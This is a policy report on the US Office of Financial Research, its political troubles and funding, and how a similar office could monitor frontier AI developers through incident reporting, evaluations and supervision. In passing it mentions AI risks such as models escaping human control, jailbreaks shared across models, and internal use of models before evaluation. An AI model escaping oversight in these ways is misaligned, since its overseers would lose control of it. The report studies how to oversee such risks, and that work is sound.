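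The OFR came closest to closing in 2025. The budget bill that the House passed on May 22 would have cut its funding to zero, according to *Saved by the Byrd?*, an article on Risk.net. The office could not have operated without that money, so many accounts describe the provision as abolition. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority but excludes provisions that are mainly about policy. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the provision did not qualify, and the final law left it out. Within weeks the Treasury was planning to cut the office's staff by about two-thirds on its own authority.

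Critics mainly argue that the OFR duplicates work other agencies already do. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, made this argument, and congressional Republicans said that the FSOC could do its own research. The argument has some merit, since the Federal Reserve publishes two financial stability reports a year, the International Monetary Fund publishes its own, and the SEC has a division for economic and risk analysis.

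The argument is weaker for data. The OFR reports that its collection on non-centrally cleared bilateral repo made more than $5 trillion of loans visible to regulators for the first time. Feldberg, a former OFR official, adds in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system* that the office's researchers warned early about a trade in which hedge funds borrow to exploit small price gaps between Treasuries and Treasury futures. After the turmoil of March 2020, they concluded that this trade had not been its biggest cause. That finding counts in favor of their objectivity because it played down their own earlier warning.

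Critics also object that the office spends compulsory fees without a yearly vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service calls this arrangement unusual for a body that is neither a regulator nor an independent agency, and Congress has debated ending it. Critics are right that the arrangement weakens Congress's control, but the cuts of 2018 and 2025 show that the executive branch controls the spending very tightly.

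Critics have also accused the OFR of collecting more data than the law allows and exposing that data to privacy and security risks. Kutler replies that the law explicitly authorizes the collection and that the office has never had a data breach. That is reassuring, but the record is short because the compulsory repo collections are recent. The loss of two-thirds of the office's technology staff will make breaches harder to prevent.

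In June 2025 more than 50 former officials, academics and business leaders, including the former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen as well as Berner and Feldberg, wrote to Congress to defend the OFR. They argued that the office fills gaps in research, that financial crises are costly and slow to recover from, and that defunding or "significantly downsizing" it would be a mistake. In the excerpt that Brookings published, they also wrote that the office's data standards and collections had "received broad support in the financial community." Risk.net wrote that the financial world "doesn't like it." Both may be true, since a firm can welcome common data standards and still resent daily reports.

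### Proposals for a stronger office

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill in January 2026 to set minimum budgets and staffing levels for the OFR and the FSOC. It appears to be the bill that Congress.wiki summarizes as the *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act*. That bill would guarantee the OFR at least $124.6 million a year, the amount the office had planned to spend in fiscal 2025 before the cuts. The minimum would rise with employment costs, and the director would have clear authority over hiring. A guaranteed minimum would fix the most obvious flaw in the fee, but it would not fill the director's post or stop a Secretary from steering the research.

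Hilary Allen's *Resurrecting the OFR*, written as the Biden administration took office, goes further. Allen proposes moving the office out of the Treasury and changing its funding, staffing, data and relations with other agencies. She wants the OFR to become a research hub that employs climate scientists, software engineers and experts on complex systems alongside economists and lawyers, because new technology and extreme weather can also start or spread a financial crisis. She argues that these experts could not work together if they were scattered across many regulators.

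Much of her argument concerns the office's culture. She worries that analysts will defer to the risk models that financial firms use, or trust their own models too much. She wants them to question accepted ideas about how crises spread and to experiment with new technology, so they need managers who tolerate failed experiments. She also argues that the FSOC needs more power and resources, because the office's warnings achieve little if the council cannot act on them.

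Allen saw the first Trump administration's cuts as a chance to rebuild the office from scratch. The Biden administration rebuilt the staff and widened the research but left the office inside the Treasury, and the next administration undid most of the growth within a year. This supports her case for moving the office out of the Treasury. Her wider agenda may also draw political opposition, because climate research was one of the Republicans' complaints about the FSOC.

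Saguato (2022), in *Rethinking the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, traces the same instability to the council's leadership. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, so it becomes active or passive as administrations change. Saguato suggests making the Federal Reserve's chair a co-chair, or creating a new systemic risk council within the Federal Reserve. The second idea is more attractive after *Slaughter*, because the Federal Reserve is one of the few bodies whose leaders may still be protected from dismissal. But it would bring the analysts closer to a regulator whose rules they might need to criticize.

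## Designing a similar office for AI: the proposals and the choices

Congress could apply the OFR to AI in two ways. It could order the existing office to study financial risk by finding out how much banks and funds have lent to or invested in the AI industry. Or it could create a new office, modeled on the OFR, to monitor AI risk. The new office would collect data from AI developers and study whether their systems could, for example, escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

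### Giving the OFR a task on AI debt

In January 2026 four Democratic senators, led by Elizabeth Warren, asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to have the FSOC investigate the AI industry's borrowing and to have the OFR compel data from lenders. Their letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) cited estimates that technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion on data centers by 2028 and cover only $1.4 trillion of it with their own money. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, would supply about $800 billion of the rest.

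The senators cited Meta's Hyperion data center as an example of debt that is hard to trace. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl used a separate company to raise nearly $30 billion, mostly as debt. Meta will rent the finished data center from that company. The rent will repay the investors, but the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet.

The Treasury did not confirm that it would investigate, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026). The FSOC had set up an AI working group in December 2025. But the council's roundtables, which the U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* page describes, are largely about how financial firms can use AI well, and financial stability is only one of several topics.

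In June, Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (S. 4743), which would take the decision away from the Treasury. Within 180 days of enactment, the OFR's director would have to order all financial companies to report their exposure to chip makers, data centers, cloud providers, AI model developers and data infrastructure, but AI developers would not have to report anything.

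For each loan or bond, a financial company would report the type, size, borrower, interest rate, term and collateral. For shares, it would report the type and size of the holding. In both cases, it would also report the AI company's subsector, revenue, net income, market value and total debt, including off-balance-sheet debt. The director could exempt small firms, including banks with less than $10 billion in assets and companies with less than $500 million of AI exposure. The director would have to subpoena any company that failed to comply.

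Within a year of enactment, the FSOC's chair would have to publish a report on the size of these exposures, the firms exposed indirectly through loans to other financial companies, and how a fall in AI investments could spread. The council would also have to issue formal recommendations, which it has rarely done. The OFR would send the unredacted data to the chairs and senior minority members of its two oversight committees in Congress.

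The bill sets the deadlines that Dodd-Frank lacked, but they are very tight. If the director took the full 180 days, the OFR, which plans to have only 72 staff, would have about six months left to collect, check and analyze the data. The bill also doesn't explain how to count shares in a company like Amazon, which rents out computing for AI but has many other businesses. It doesn't require repeat reports or set rules for how the four lawmakers must protect the data.

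The U.S. Senate (2026) referred the bill to its Banking Committee on June 10. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027.

Hilary Allen, who wants to rebuild the OFR, endorsed the bill as "an important first step." She also argued, in an opinion piece for The Information, that regulators need a revived OFR to keep up as banks and advisers increasingly use machine learning to grant credit, manage risk and build portfolios.

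*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical monograph, makes this concern more precise by showing that when many financial agents run on the same AI model, adding more agents does not reduce the risk. Suppose 1,000 funds use trading agents that each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail on a typical day. If every failure comes from a flaw in one shared model, all 1,000 fail together about one day in a hundred. The Warren bill would not reveal this danger because it concerns money invested in AI companies, not the models that banks use. The OFR could probably ask about those models under its existing powers.

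### Rival designs for a separate office

No published proposal for monitoring AI developers appears to name the OFR as its model, so the comparison from here on is this report's own inference from the office's record.

The proposal closest to the OFR is Mehta's (2026) *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which borrows from the FSOC and from Basel III, the international rules on bank capital. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would look for problems shared by more than one company, such as a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that works against two companies' models. A single developer cannot see that pattern, just as a single dealer could not see all of a hedge fund's repo loans. Mehta's system would go further than the OFR by limiting how a company uses its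 models when its scores are worrying.

Several other proposals build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier AI models. It had about $15 million in 2026 and depends on voluntary agreements with developers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision that month to use export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. CAISI is as exposed to politics as the OFR, but it lacks the OFR's legal powers and fee funding.

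OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and eventually require it to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, so, like the OFR, it would inform decisions without making them. OpenAI has an interest in a weak evaluator, and its proposal would let a developer release a model if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline. An administration could therefore defeat the requirement by understaffing CAISI.

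The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites." OpenAI does acknowledge that CAISI must first build its expertise. Funding for that is uncertain, since a House bill would raise CAISI's budget to only $20 million.

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a different design, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA is a private body, funded by brokers and supervised by the SEC, that writes and enforces rules for brokers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a detailed version for AI. Frontier developers would have to join, and the body would test their models, audit them and punish violations. Thomas would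 not put a group like the FSOC in charge because such committees "have proved cumbersome," and argues that after *Slaughter* a private board offers better protection from the President than any agency can.

The industry could end up controlling its own watchdog. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, doubt that a board's composition is enough, and compare the arrangement to the credit ratings that bond issuers paid for before the 2008 crisis.

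Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government regulator industry funding and the freedom to set its own pay, but argues that in practice Congress never combines the two. The OFR is a partial counterexample because Congress gave it both, though in its early years it paid economists less than the Federal Reserve did.

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes an endowed research institution outside both government and industry, with about 14 scholars and $12 million a year. It would study companies' incentives and whether their safety policies work, without access to their models. It could criticize anyone but could not discover a danger that a company kept secret.

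New York has already passed a law that will have an office in its Department of Financial Services oversee frontier AI developers from January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Like the OFR, the office will be able to require reports and will charge large companies for its costs. It will also answer to the head of a larger department, according to the New York State Senate's text of the law. The federal government may try to overturn the law, because President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI rules that they consider too burdensome.

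| Design | How it gets information | Power over developers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFR, for comparison | Compulsory reports and subpoenas | None over conduct | Large banks |
| CAISI in 2026 | Voluntary testing | None | Mainly Congress |
| OpenAI's larger CAISI | Compulsory testing before release | Recommendations only | Congress |
| FINRA-style body | Compulsory tests and audits | Writes and enforces rules | Computing providers |
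| Research institution | Works without model access | None | Endowment |
| New York's office | Compulsory reports | Writes rules; the state can impose fines | Large developers |

### Which developers report, and what

New York's law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Thomas would start with the same computing threshold but let the supervising agency replace it with a test of capability. That flexibility matters because a computing threshold misses more of the dangerous models as developers learn to train strong ones with less computing.

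Congress dealt with a similar boundary problem in finance by letting the OFR demand reports from any financial company, not only banks. An AI office could likewise require regular reports from a short list of companies and have broad authority to question others, including the cloud companies that rent out computing power.

Incidents are the easiest thing to report. New York developers will have 72 hours to send the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the law's threshold is high, and unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, counts only if it results in death or injury. An office meant to spot trouble early would also need reports of near misses.

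Internal use is harder to observe and may matter more. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so a test at release can come too late. New York will require large developers to submit a summary every three months of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. A summary gives the company's conclusion but not the evidence behind it. Mehta would have companies submit test results and transcripts as well. OpenAI would add measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI development, which policymakers have no reliable way to track.

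The OFR learned most about repo by collecting data on individual loans instead of totals. A comparable dataset for AI might have one entry for each large training run, with its dates, the computing power used, the evaluation results and the model's uses inside the company.

### Making developers answer and officials respond

Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers now decide for each release whether to give outside evaluators access. A voluntary trial can help an office work out what to ask for, as the OFR's trials did for repo. To avoid a delay like the OFR's of almost fourteen years, a law for AI could limit the trial to one year and then make reports compulsory. After *Slaughter*, however, giving the office the power to compel reports would probably allow the President to dismiss its head at will.

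An AI office would also need someone with the authority to act on its warnings. The FSOC brings together regulators with authority over banks and markets, but no federal agency has comparable authority over frontier AI developers. Mehta proposes assigning each kind of threat in advance to a working group with a prepared response, and sending the worst cases to the National Security Council. OpenAI proposes that developers publish CAISI's findings and their own responses.

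Neither plan requires the government to explain why it ignored a warning. Congress could require a named official, such as the Commerce Secretary, to answer each formal warning in writing within 30 days. This would identify who made the decision, though it would not ensure that the decision was good.

### Money, staff and secrets

A fee on developers would be easy to collect but would make the office dependent on very few payers. If six companies equally split a budget the size of the OFR's in fiscal 2025, each would pay about $17 million, and losing one would cost the office a sixth of its budget. Thomas would instead charge computing providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. Thomas would also have Congress set a minimum and a maximum fee, as a share of spending on computing, whereas the OFR's fee has no such minimum.

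An office with the OFR's budget could hire few engineers at AI salaries. Thomas uses $1 million a year as the benchmark for a good AI engineer. At that rate, the $100.5 million the OFR spent in fiscal 2025 would pay for about 100 engineers and leave almost nothing for computing, offices or support staff. The OFR's total spending averaged about $530,000 per full-time equivalent.

One hundred people might still be enough to watch the leading companies. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that compares AI with banking and nuclear power, reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. It counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier. Supervising them at the same ratio would take 45 to 120 staff, some of whom could be lawyers or analysts on lower pay.

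Computing is the bigger gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimated that an expanded CAISI with secure computing facilities would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

Ordinary civil service pay would make recruitment very difficult. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The paper proposes a laboratory that an outside organization would run for the Commerce Department, with more freedom to set pay. Recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to set up, and this one would still depend on money from Congress.

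An AI office would find it harder than the OFR to keep its information secret. Its evaluations, if leaked, might show an attacker how to misuse a model, whereas a leaked trading position can cost a firm money. Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with access to every frontier developer to become a major target for spies. They propose three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Mehta would keep model weights and user data out of the reports and restrict by law what the government may do with the rest, because officials could use that information to coerce a developer that had fallen out of favor.

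Publishing only aggregated figures, as the OFR does for hedge funds, protects confidential data less well with three to six developers, because a company could subtract its own numbers from the total and estimate its rivals' figures. The OFR's one-year ban on joining the industry would also be harder on AI engineers, who have few comparable employers. A shorter ban, or one limited to staff who see the most sensitive data, might be a fair compromise.

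### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

The OFR can add up a hedge fund's loans from ten dealers because all of them are in dollars. AI evaluation results have no common unit that would let an office add them up, and researchers disagree about what many of the evaluations measure.

Mehta tries to create common units. One of them, "effective compute-at-risk," multiplies the computing used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many users and systems it reaches. A model with half the autonomy and a fifth of the reach of the most extreme systems in the industry would score 10 percent of its training computing.

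Both factors are measured relative to the industry's frontier, so a model's score can fall when a competitor releases a more autonomous one, even though the first model is as dangerous as before. A fully isolated model would score almost zero, so Mehta adds a minimum score for highly capable models. Mehta presents these measures as estimates to test in trials and acknowledges that they could give false assurance.

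Finance also had regulators long before it had the OFR, so the OFR could draw on their reports and expertise. An AI office would have to build most of its reporting and expertise itself, and quickly. Mehta puts the cycle of AI progress at weeks to quarters, compared with several years for the credit cycle. AI also has no equivalent of the central bank, which can lend during a panic when monitoring fails.

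The best reply is that AI has few frontier developers. An office could agree on a reporting format with six companies much faster than the OFR could with a whole market, and its staff could get to know each company well. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* goes further, arguing that the lack of settled measures strengthens the case for close supervision, because officials who cannot write a good standard form need the freedom to ask follow-up questions. It admits that this closeness also makes it easier for companies to win over their supervisors.

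This reply is convincing about collecting data, but it also points to a limit of the OFR's design. The OFR's special contribution is to combine records from many firms, none of which can see the whole market. Combining reports could also reveal some AI risks, such as a flaw that several companies' models share. But one company's model could do great harm by itself, and combining reports would not reveal a danger that the company had missed or concealed. To find it, officials would have to test the model and examine the company's records themselves, which goes beyond the OFR's powers.
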